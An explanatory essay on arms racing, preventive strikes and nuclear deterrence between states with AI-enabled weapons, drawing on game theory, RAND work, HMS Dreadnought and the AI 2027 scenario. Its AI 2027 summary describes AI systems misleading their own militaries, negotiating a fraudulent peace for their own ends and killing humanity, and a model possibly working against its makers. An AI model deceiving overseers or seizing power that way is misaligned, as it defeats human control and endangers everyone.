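# Racing, first strikes and restraint between states with AI-enabled weapons

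## Background: three ways a state can be first

States have often tried to get a new weapon before their rivals, and they have sometimes attacked a rival to stop it from getting one. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant to both because it may speed up weapons design and may itself operate some weapons. An AI-enabled weapon is one that advanced AI designed, made practical or operates. Much of the debate is about biological weapons and about cyber weapons, which damage or disable computer systems and whatever those systems control. Scholars of international security ask what a state gains by having such a weapon first, when the prospect of that gain drives rivals to race or attack each other, and whether a government with a temporary lead would refrain from using the weapon.

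An invented case makes these questions easier to separate. State A and State B both have nuclear weapons. An AI system in State A finds a way to disable much of State B's infrastructure, including its power grid and telephone network. A's intelligence service expects B to have an equal capability against A in six months. B suspects it is behind but does not know by how much.

### Three decisions

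A's government has found a weakness but is still some way from having a weapon, so it must decide whether to develop one before B does. If it goes ahead, it must decide whether to use the weapon during the months when B has no equivalent. It must also decide whether to attack B's programme, for example by sabotaging the data centre where B's AI runs, so that B never catches up. People who argue about "being first" often switch between these decisions, although each depends on a different comparison.

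The case for developing first is that A is better off owning the weapon than it would be if B alone owned it. Even without firing it, A can threaten B, bargain from strength, and repair the same weaknesses in its own grid before B finds them. The case against is that hurried work may go wrong, and B may speed up once it learns what A is doing. How much A gains depends on whether the weapon is merely useful or is a "wonder weapon", a term that RAND, an American research organisation, uses for a sudden AI-made capability that gives its owner a decisive military edge.

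A can use the weapon first, now, or keep it in reserve. The choice depends most on what B has left the day after an attack. If B still has nuclear weapons that A cannot reach, A will have blacked out B's cities and exposed its own to nuclear retaliation, which is far worse. A may also lose the weapon by using it, since B's engineers will study the attack and fix the vulnerability. The reason to use it now is that A's advantage will run out in six months even if A waits.

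A could attack B's programme without using the new weapon, for example by hitting a data centre with ordinary missiles. The case for attacking depends on forecasts of how dangerous B would be in six months, and of whether an attack would end B's programme or only delay it and leave B angrier and better protected. B may also be tempted to attack A, perhaps more strongly, because B is losing ground. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that hostile states may become more likely to take extreme preventive action if American AI development looks threatening enough to them. Their argument applies even if the feared capability is technically impossible, provided the other government believes in it.

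A government can answer yes to one of these questions and no to the others. For example, A might build the weapon to avoid being unarmed against B's, but decide not to fire it because B has nuclear missiles, and not to sabotage B's laboratories because it doubts that would work.

### Terms from deterrence and game theory

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from acting by convincing it that the action would fail or do it more harm than good. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to attacks on AI programmes. B can rely on denial, by hiding or hardening its data centres so that an attack would probably fail, or on punishment, by threatening to retaliate against A's cities. Mueller adds reassurance and reward, such as openness about the programme or an offer to share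 technology, which make leaving B alone more attractive than attacking it. The threat of punishment is less effective against a cyberattack or sabotage than against a missile strike, because the attacker may be hard to identify, and one that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation.

A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. If B keeps missile submarines hidden at sea, A cannot escape retaliation by destroying B's airfields and silos. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that states' mutual vulnerability to retaliation would probably persist even with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economic and military tasks. Patell and Guest cite writers who think AGI might end this vulnerability, but they consider the possibility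 speculative.

The security dilemma is the problem that what one state does to be safer makes another less safe. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Suppose A uses its AI to search for software flaws only to protect its own grid. B runs similar software, so to B the search looks like preparation for an attack. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when the means of attack and defence look the same. AI meets the second condition. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, point out that the civilian and military uses of AI often work in the same way, so a rival would have to inspect economic and military secrets to tell them apart.

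Game theory describes such situations using payoffs, numbers that represent how much a player values each outcome. Suppose states A and B each score 4 if they alone develop the weapon, 3 if neither does, 2 if both do, and 1 if only their rival does. If B holds off, A scores 4 by developing the weapon and 3 by holding off. If B develops it, A scores 2 by developing it too and 1 by holding off. Developing the weapon is therefore A's dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the other side does. B has the same payoffs, so both develop the weapon and score 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have scored if both had held off. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

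These results depend on the payoffs chosen. Suppose the score for a race is 0 instead of 2, because hurried development could end in a disaster for both states. Developing is then no longer dominant, since if B is already racing, A scores 1 by staying out and 0 by joining. The decision to use the weapon has its own payoffs. If B can retaliate with nuclear weapons after any attack, firing may score below waiting in every case, and A then does best to build the weapon but never fire it.

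"Striking first" covers two kinds of attack. In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes because it believes the enemy is about to. For example, B's spies report that A will shut down the grid tonight, so B attacks this afternoon. In a preventive attack, a state strikes now because it expects the balance of power to shift against it later. If A bombs B's laboratory in the second month, when B has no weapon and no plan to use one, that attack is preventive.

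In both cases a government acts on an estimate. A's figure of six months could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, and B is guessing at the size of a lead it cannot see. Mueller's paper focuses on this uncertainty, since fear of a disarming strike could lead a government to act even if the strike were technically infeasible. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, goes further and argues that the main danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states know least about each other's progress.

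### A published scenario: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is the fullest public attempt to put these decisions into a story. It narrates the arrival of AI far beyond human ability, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The story's leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are both fictional.

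In the scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain by six months. Beijing responds by drawing its AI companies into one national effort. Early in 2027 OpenBrain shows its newest model to the American government. Officials care most about its use in cyberwarfare. The model is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. China then steals the model. The President retaliates with cyberattacks meant to sabotage DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already cut its main computing site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

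By August 2027 American officials are asking whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to use force against Chinese data centres, and hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. China's overtures about an arms control treaty lead nowhere.

The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using an OpenBrain model that may be working against its makers. In the ending where the race continues, China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the United States refuses because it is ahead. AI systems on each side then persuade their own military that the other is building terrifying weapons, including drones, missiles and the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. Both sides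 build up arms in 2028 and reach a fraudulent peace agreement in 2029, negotiated by AI systems that serve their own ends. In 2030 the successor those systems jointly designed kills humanity with biological weapons. In the other ending, the United States slows down, brings in outside oversight and eventually makes a deal with China's AI.

The race ending matches State A's three decisions only in part. Both governments try to develop first, and the United States attacks its rival's programme and plans to do so again with greater force. But neither government uses a disabling weapon on the other's society, and an AI that no state controls carries out the biological attack. In its summary, *AI 2027* nevertheless concludes that such a race must end in war, a deal or effective surrender, reasoning that the leader will by default acquire a decisive military advantage. The conclusion depends mostly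 on that premise, which Fearon's argument about nuclear retaliation challenges.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The project's later update, for the second quarter of 2026, put the figure at roughly 70 to 90 per cent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the project dropped some older predictions in between. These included benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, one of which had predicted much faster progress than occurred. The project calculates that, at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, an AI company would reach the point in mid-2027 where it would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

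These grades mostly measure how fast AI improves and the industry grows. They are much weaker evidence about how governments behave, because the theft, the sabotage and the war plans are all predicted for 2027 or later. One large geopolitical prediction, that China would consolidate its AI companies in mid-2026, can already be checked, and the AI Futures Project concedes that this does not seem to have happened.

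### Governments and laboratories in 2026

The main states in this debate are the United States and China. The AI Futures Project, using an index that combines many benchmarks, estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months, close to the gap between States A and B. But a gap in general ability does not translate directly into a gap in weapons, because a state that lags on benchmarks may still put more effort into one military use.

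Private firms, not the government, build the leading American models. In 2025 the Department of Defense awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Patell and Guest cite these awards to explain why a foreign government might disregard the legal distinction between company and state. The state can buy a capability from an independent firm, much as it buys most of its weapons from contractors. These ties may also become closer. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, expects Washington to push AI companies towards becoming defence contractors without fully nationalising them.

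A rival may also see close ties between a laboratory and its government where few exist. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. It was built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, yet the analysts consistently linked the laboratory's abilities to the power of the American state. This inference is reasonable for a cautious planner, because B cannot read A's classified contracts. If B wrongly assumes that a laboratory will keep its discoveries from A's military, it may learn of the mistake only when A attacks. Assuming close ties is also risky, because B may mistake a commercial product launch for a military advance and respond to a capability that A's military does not have.

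The number of leading firms also affects whether a rival state would attack a programme. *AI 2027* placed OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, but the AI Futures Project judged early in 2026 that the top American companies were within about two months of one another. If that holds, sabotaging one laboratory would delay the United States very little. The rival would have to disrupt several companies at once, which would be harder to do, harder to hide and more likely to start a war.

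## First-mover advantage: what it is and how long it lasts

First-mover advantage is the difference between what a state gains from being first and what it gains from being second. If a state expects to have its weapon six months before its rival, the value of that lead depends on how the state would have fared if the rival had got there first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) expresses the advantage as A − B, where A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first and B is the payoff to the other.

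In their model, coming first and coming second both have positive payoffs, because the slower country can still adopt the technology once it exists. If coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 8, the first-mover advantage is only 2, however useful the technology is. With weapons, coming second can have a negative payoff, because a state whose rival owns a disabling weapon may be worse off than if nobody had built one. If coming second is worth −5 and coming first is still worth 10, the advantage rises to 15.

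The size of a state's lead depends partly on how much its weapon lets it do that others can't. It also depends on how long its armed forces take to turn an AI model into a reliable weapon, and how long rivals take to copy that weapon. The lead may fade, or it may grow if the state can use its better AI to build even better AI.

The two delays are easy to confuse. Suppose State A has a suitable model in January and State B has one in July. If each needs four months to turn the model into a working weapon, they are armed in May and November, still six months apart. But if State A needs nine months, because its military tests slowly and its software is old, and State B needs only two, State B is armed in September, a month before State A. State A's usable lead is the gap between the models, plus the time State B needs to field the weapon, minus the time State A needs.

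### Wonder weapons

RAND's work on wonder weapons is mainly about the size of the advantage. Mitre (2025) set out one scenario in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee that draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd a month earlier. He asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human ones. Such a workforce could search an enemy's software for flaws on a scale that no intelligence agency can match today.

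Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a capability so good at finding and exploiting those flaws that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back by cyber means. The phrase adapts an idea from nuclear strategy, in which a "splendid" first strike would destroy an enemy's arsenal before it could be used. The cyber version is much more limited, because an enemy that has lost its hackers' tools may still have its missiles. Even a complete advantage in cyber warfare could therefore give no protection against other kinds of attack.

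The testimony also describes a slower way AGI could change the balance of power, in which militaries adopt it widely and it alters basic contests such as the one between hidden forces and the sensors looking for them. Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose history of military innovation suggests that the ability to adopt a technology matters more than being the first to invent it. If that pattern holds, the country with the best laboratory may gain less than the country whose armed forces reorganise fastest. A wonder weapon would be an exception, because it would give its owner a large edge before anyone had time to reorganise.

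Nobody has shown that such a weapon is possible, and a state might have a suitable model without knowing it. In filmed remarks that accompany the testimony, Mitre urged the government to give military operators access to advanced AI so they could experiment with it and look for pathways to a wonder weapon. That search would use up some of the leader's six months.

### Temporary and decisive leads

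Some writers expect the first mover to gain far more than a useful head start. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as superiority great enough for "complete world domination". *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) starts from this definition to study economic leads. In practical terms, a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can impose its preferred outcomes on all its rivals and keep that position.

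State A's weapon does not meet this standard, because State B would still have nuclear missiles and would have the same weapon in six months. An advantage can also be enormous but temporary, like the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. A modest lead could become decisive if it kept growing, or if the leader used it to stop everyone else from catching up. This last possibility makes even a short lead alarming to a rival. Being able to dominate is different from intending to, as Sytsma points out, but a rival can often see the ability more clearly than the intent.

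### HMS *Dreadnought*

The British battleship HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906, shows how hard it can be to measure what a state gains by going first. It carried ten heavy guns, while most battleships of the time carried four and a mixture of lighter ones. Its steam turbines also made it faster than any other battleship. Germany's first comparable ship, the *Nassau*, did not enter service until October 1909, giving Britain a lead of nearly three years over its main rival.

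The ship also reduced the value of every older battleship, and Britain owned more of those than anyone else. Germany could not have matched the old British fleet for decades, but it began only a few ships behind in the new class. Critics at the time complained that the Admiralty had thrown away its superiority.

First-mover advantage depends on how going first compares with going second, whereas their complaint compares Britain's position before and after *Dreadnought*. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had published the case for an all-big-gun battleship in 1903, and the United States Navy was already working on one. If another navy had launched the first, Britain's old fleet would have lost its value anyway, and Britain would have had nothing to replace it with. Britain may well have preferred that nobody build such ships, but since somebody was going to, it was better off going first.

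Britain was still ahead in 1914, but by then the three-year start it had gained through invention mattered much less than the shipyards and money that let it keep outbuilding Germany.

An AI-enabled cyber weapon could have a similar effect on its owner. If the leading state's armed forces rely more heavily on computer networks than its rivals' do, a technique for breaking into networks threatens the leader most once it spreads. The comparison is weaker on timing, because a battleship took years to build and was visible in the dockyard, whereas a spy can copy a stolen AI model in hours.

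### How fast leads in AI erode

The best public evidence on copying comes from open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power, including a government without a leading laboratory of its own, can run and modify the models. Epoch AI, a research organisation tracking AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this on an index that combines many benchmarks, where the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

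Leads are not clearly getting shorter. Epoch AI previously estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes it as slightly wider than in October 2025. The lag also varies with the task. On a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese models trail American ones in general by about the same amount, though the two figures compare different groups of models.

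If a state is four months ahead of its rival and both keep improving at the same pace, it stays ahead indefinitely but has each new ability to itself for only four months. Whether that is enough depends on the weapon. Four months is long enough to carry out a prepared cyberattack, but very short for a military that needs two years to approve new equipment.

These figures, like the estimate for Chinese models, are a poor guide to weapons because the index covers mostly civilian skills. It also compares released models, so a government with access to a laboratory's unreleased work could be further ahead than the public gap suggests. A rival that steals a model, on the other hand, closes the gap at once. Even then, two states with identical models might have different weapons. If State A has used its model to find a flaw in State B's power grid, State B would still have to look in the right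 place to find that flaw, even with an equally good model.

### The case for coming second

A country can sometimes gain more by coming second than by coming first, in which case A − B is negative. A latecomer can learn from the leader's mistakes and adopt a more mature technology at lower cost. Abraham and colleagues did not model this possibility, but they accept that it is plausible and could change what each country chooses to do.

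In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that accidents could erode a first-mover advantage. He expects AI systems to cause frequent damage, from leaked data to disrupted infrastructure, as firms and governments come to depend on them. Countries would keep accumulating the benefits of AI and the costs of its failures long after the first one developed advanced AI, so a country that handled failures better could overtake one that started earlier. In Jackson's hypothetical example, the runner-up overtakes the first country with AI-related costs just 5 per cent lower.

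That result depends on how large the costs are. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a month, and accidents cost the winner 90, leaving it 10. The runner-up starts six months later, but its costs are 5 per cent lower, at 85.5, so it keeps 14.5 a month. Its total gain passes the winner's about 19 months after the winner began. Now suppose accidents cost the winner only 20. The runner-up's costs are then 19, so it gains 81 a month against the winner's 80 and needs about 40 years to catch up. Resilience can make up for a late start within a reasonable time only if AI is nearly as harmful as it is useful, or if the runner-up is much better at managing the harm.

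The argument also applies poorly to weapons, because it assumes that the runner-up can keep competing. If the winner used its head start to disable the runner-up's data centres, low losses from accidents would not help the runner-up. Jackson's case is more persuasive for economic competition, where a country that comes second can still trade, learn and buy what the leader has developed.

### When a lead feeds on itself

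Copying and learning may not be enough to close the gap if AI takes over AI research. Suppose automation made State A's research four times as fast. In the six months before State B reached the same point, State A would do work that would have taken two years at the old pace. State B would then be further behind than when it started.

Sytsma simulated two rival economies over 20 years. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. The leader begins with a head start of between three months and two years. The gap tended to close in about a fifth of the 4,000 simulations, whatever the length of the head start. In about half of them, the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's. A longer head start made this outcome more common. Where investment responded quickly to new opportunities,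 the share rose from 46 per cent with a three-month start to 62 per cent with a two-year one.

In 96 per cent of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, AI sped up its own improvement. A lead can also grow without this, because a country that uses AI widely learns how to improve it, and better AI then spreads more widely. If hardware is plentiful, the gap widens when the product of the strengths of these two effects exceeds the product of the rates at which leads in quality and use would otherwise fade. In one of Sytsma's examples, both effects are 0.9 and both rates are 0.2 a year, so the gap widens (0.81 against 0.04). In another, the effects are 0.05 and 0.1 and both rates are 0.25, so the follower catches up (0.005 against 0.0625). But only two simulations reached a hundredfold gap through this loop alone. Another 80 did so because the leader kept investing its extra income in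 hardware.

The proportions reflect Sytsma's assumptions more than they predict the future. Sytsma chose the yearly rate at which a technology lead grows or shrinks from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so most of the simulations were set up so that better AI would widen the lead. The upper limit depends on a guess that a quarter of the leader's faster software progress would survive imitation by others. Sytsma presents the results as possible outcomes under different conditions, not as forecasts.

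Even in simulations where AI accelerated its own progress, the income gap took about ten years on average to reach a factor of 100. The model measures income rather than military power, and a weapon might matter much sooner. Still, a follower with ten years' warning has time to arm itself, steal the technology or attack. The simulations are much better evidence that leads could become permanent than that a six-month lead would be decisive within those six months.

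### Acting on a believed advantage

Governments will have to decide before anyone knows which of these accounts is right. If the true advantage of being first is 2 but a government believes it is 15, the government will accept risks that make sense only at 15.

Some evidence of this comes from exercises in which RAND asked participants to advise the American government on a sudden advance towards AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their advice, and people who already favour aggressive policies may be more inclined to believe in the advantage. But the participants disagreed about what AGI was and how much time was left, which suggests that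 real advisers looking at the same events could also reach very different conclusions.

A mistaken belief can be hard to correct once two rivals share it. If State A rushes because it overestimates the advantage of coming first, State B may take the rush as proof that the advantage is real and speed up too. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see an all-out race driven by the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage as a serious danger to the United States. They recommend making the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, these preparations would raise the payoff from coming second and so reduce the advantage of coming first. The preparations would calm a race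 only if leaders trusted them to work, because a government that still expected to be defenceless in second place would have the same reason to hurry.

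## Could AI disarm a nuclear-armed rival?

AI could give one state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if three conditions hold. The leading state must be able to escape nuclear retaliation, either by disarming its rival in a first strike or through a near-perfect defence against whatever the rival launches. Advanced AI must be able to supply one of these capabilities. The rival must also be unable to adapt before the leader acts.

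States need to escape retaliation because nuclear weapons change how they bargain with each other. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares a great-power conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. Nuclear weapons make it more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one.

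Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and expanded on it in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy points out that the combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they can do little to coerce it on issues it cares about. On this view, wealth created by AI would not let a state dominate a rival that could still destroy its cities.

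### Finding every submarine and launcher

To carry out a "splendid" first strike, a state must first find every weapon in its rival's arsenal. Submarines are the hardest to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and radar is of little use because seawater blocks it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to reveal a pattern that a human analyst would miss.

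Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects large satellite constellations to do much of the submarine detection, using radar to detect the wakes of moving submarines and lasers to detect stationary ones in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would reveal positions only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to take over the tracking. Winter-Levy doubts that drones could manage this soon, because most cannot operate for long and can communicate covertly only over short distances. State B could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false contacts. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Fearon notes, the United States, Russia and China could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces.

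AI has better prospects against the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. American satellites and other sensors probably collect more data than analysts can examine, and parades in Beijing provide plenty of pictures for training software to recognise the launchers. Even if the software only narrowed down the area where a truck might be, State A would need fewer warheads to cover that area. But even without AI as good as A's, State B can hide its trucks cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building dummy vehicles and moving the trucks under cloud cover.

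One side can still fall behind for years. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. According to Winter-Levy, that advantage never came close to making a splendid first strike possible.

### Odds that nobody can test

Suppose State B has 200 nuclear targets, counting each submarine, silo, launcher and bomber as one, and State A has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance that no target survives is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. On average, two targets survive. A surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

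Small changes in reliability greatly change the answer. At 98 per cent, A's chance of complete success falls below 2 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it rises to 82 per cent. A's leaders would therefore have to know their attack's reliability to within a fraction of a percentage point. Small arsenals are also much more exposed than large ones. Against a state with only 20 targets, the original 99 per cent reliability would give A an 82 per cent chance of complete success.

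Fearon argues that no government could know its odds this precisely. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps by sensors, missiles and crews, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. AI might produce better simulations, but without real test data it would be very hard to tell whether their forecasts had improved or were badly misleading.

In a real attack, strikes on different targets would also not succeed or fail independently. If A's software misidentified one type of decoy, dozens of launchers might survive together. Correlation can also help the attacker. If a single method works against either every target or none, the chance of complete success is the chance that the method works. But A would then be risking its cities on one untested method.

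Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks better computers could not solve the problem. His book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) examines sensor fusion, which combines many incomplete readings into one picture of where everything is. Fearon summarises Geist's argument as a claim from theoretical computer science that an attacker attempting a splendid first strike has too little information and faces a problem too complex for any computer, however powerful. Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. A review of the book in Insight Turkey describes his "fog-of-war machines", deception systems that use deepfakes, false signals and radar tricks to exploit an enemy's blind spots.

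Other experts expect the searcher to win. The Arms Control Association's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a review that shares the book's title, cites Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, who worries that sensors everywhere, paired with analysis of huge datasets, could let adversaries reliably detect even mobile missiles and submarines. Winter-Levy agrees that the technical problems are very hard but is not sure he would call them computationally impossible. His caution seems right, since a problem with no exact solution can still have good approximate ones. But an approximate answer is much less useful here, because A could lose several cities if it missed one submarine in a hundred.

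Some strategists would accept less than complete success. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing disagreement between those who think an attack that destroys 90 per cent of an arsenal is still a catastrophe for the attacker and those who favour "damage limitation". The second view has long shaped American policy, and its supporters see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. In the example, they would care less about the 13 per cent chance of complete success than about the average of two surviving weapons. Better technology cannot settle how much damage a government would accept, because that is a political judgement.

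### Cutting off the order to retaliate

State A might instead try to stop B's leaders from ordering retaliation. The American network for nuclear command, control and communications consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and command centres. A cyberattack on a network like this could disable early warning or block orders to missile crews. Winter-Levy considers a cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command and control, and the hardest to assess. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to hack warning systems outright, but he suggests that flaws found by models such as Anthropic's Mythos could delay a response or make B's officers doubt what their screens show.

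The main protection is an air gap, meaning a system has no connection to outside networks. Some messages, such as those to submarines, must still travel by radio, and Fearon suggests protecting them with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. States can also run several networks on different software, so one flaw does not disable them all.

The attacker again has trouble testing its weapon. If A tried its malware on B's real network, B might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. A could build a copy of the network and test the malware there, but the copy would be only as accurate as A's knowledge of some of B's best-protected secrets.

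Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system was designed to trigger retaliation automatically if its data indicated that an attack had destroyed the national leadership. Fearon adds that the loss of communications would be temporary, so A would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A cyberattack might give A time for a first strike, but A would still have to find the submarines.

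### Stopping the missiles in flight

A missile defence has less than 30 minutes to stop most land-based missiles flying between the United States and Russia or China. In that time it must detect the launch, track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and hit them. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

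AI could improve tracking and help design lighter interceptors. It could also learn to recognise decoys, but it would need reliable data on what B's decoys look like, and B has a strong incentive to falsify that data during its missile tests. B can also make its attack harder to predict. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses between plans by flipping a coin in private. A's system cannot reliably predict the choice before the order goes out, however intelligent it is. Missiles that change course unpredictably use the same principle.

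States can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon says worry about American missile defence appears to have contributed to such projects. A state that feared a perfect missile defence could also hide nuclear weapons near its enemy in advance.

Defence looks more useful after a first strike, because it has fewer missiles to stop. Suppose the two survivors from the earlier example launch a total of 20 single-warhead missiles, and A's defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average two get through, and the chance that none does is about 12 per cent. A supporter of damage limitation would see two as a large improvement over 20. Most governments would probably still see two nuclear explosions in their cities as a disaster that no gain from the attack could justify.

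### If AI removes several obstacles at once

Many of these countermeasures work because a decoy or an extra missile costs less than the equipment needed to defeat it. Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this. By the mid-2030s, he suggests, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the leading state while its rivals' costs stayed the same. The leader could then build radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of space-based interceptors at the same time. In his illustration, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, adding interceptors would cost less than adding missiles.

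That would be a hundredfold fall. With the tenfold fall that Pimpale predicts, an interceptor would cost as much as a missile, and B's decoys would still be cheaper than either. His evidence does not clearly support a tenfold fall either. He cites the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where production makes up between 31 and 51 per cent of spending and the rest goes on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that other work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Any further saving would have to come from production, which includes materials, welding and assembly. Pimpale expects larger savings on defence equipment, where documentation and security clearances add to the cost, but he does not show that they would be large enough.

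Part of Pimpale's case does not depend on AI. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press studied counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. They found that missiles had become far more accurate since the Cold War. A warhead that lands within metres of a silo can destroy it with a much smaller explosion and cause little or no fallout. Drawing on their work, Pimpale estimates that a counterforce strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken a leader's moral and political reasons for holding back. However, an attacker must still find an enemy's submarines before it can destroy them.

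AI might also make submarines easier to find by speeding up research. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. The next decade would then bring advances that would have taken a century at the old pace, all before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed. A seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of earlier research. They do not predict that this will happen, and they say there is no sound way yet to project AI's effect on science.

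Whether B could adapt in time depends partly on what kind of breakthrough A makes. B would see A filling the ocean with sensors or launching thousands of interceptors, and would have years to respond. But if A only improved its analysis of data it already collected, Winter-Levy warns, B might not know that anything had changed. This kind of hidden breakthrough seems the most likely way for A to gain a brief opening, but A's own leaders would find it hard to trust. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

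Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says that to gain a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals, the leading state would have to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal simultaneously without suffering unacceptable damage. An American strike that disarmed China would still leave Russia's weapons. Patell and Guest cite forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that the technical conditions make such an advantage unlikely even for a state with a monopoly on powerful AI.

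### Fear of a strike that would fail

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that deterrence depends less on AGI's actual effects than on what leaders believe about them. This is the basis for his warning that a government might act on fear of a strike that is not feasible. Even if Fearon is right about the odds, his argument might not reassure a president whose advisers think the rival is close to a breakthrough.

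Even if both governments agreed on the odds, they could react very differently. In the example with 200 targets, there is an 87 per cent chance that some of B's weapons would survive an attack, which gives A a strong reason not to launch one. But B could still lose its entire deterrent, and few governments would ignore a 13 per cent risk of that, even if they thought an attack unlikely.

B might consider attacking A's AI programme, but it also has less drastic ways to protect its deterrent. It could build more warheads and disperse its launchers. It could let lower-ranking officers order a launch in case A cut off the leadership, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. These measures would make a first strike by A even less likely to succeed. But launch on warning would give B's officers less time to recognise a false alarm,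 and delegating launch authority would allow more people to start a nuclear war.

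## AI-enabled cyber weapons and when to use them

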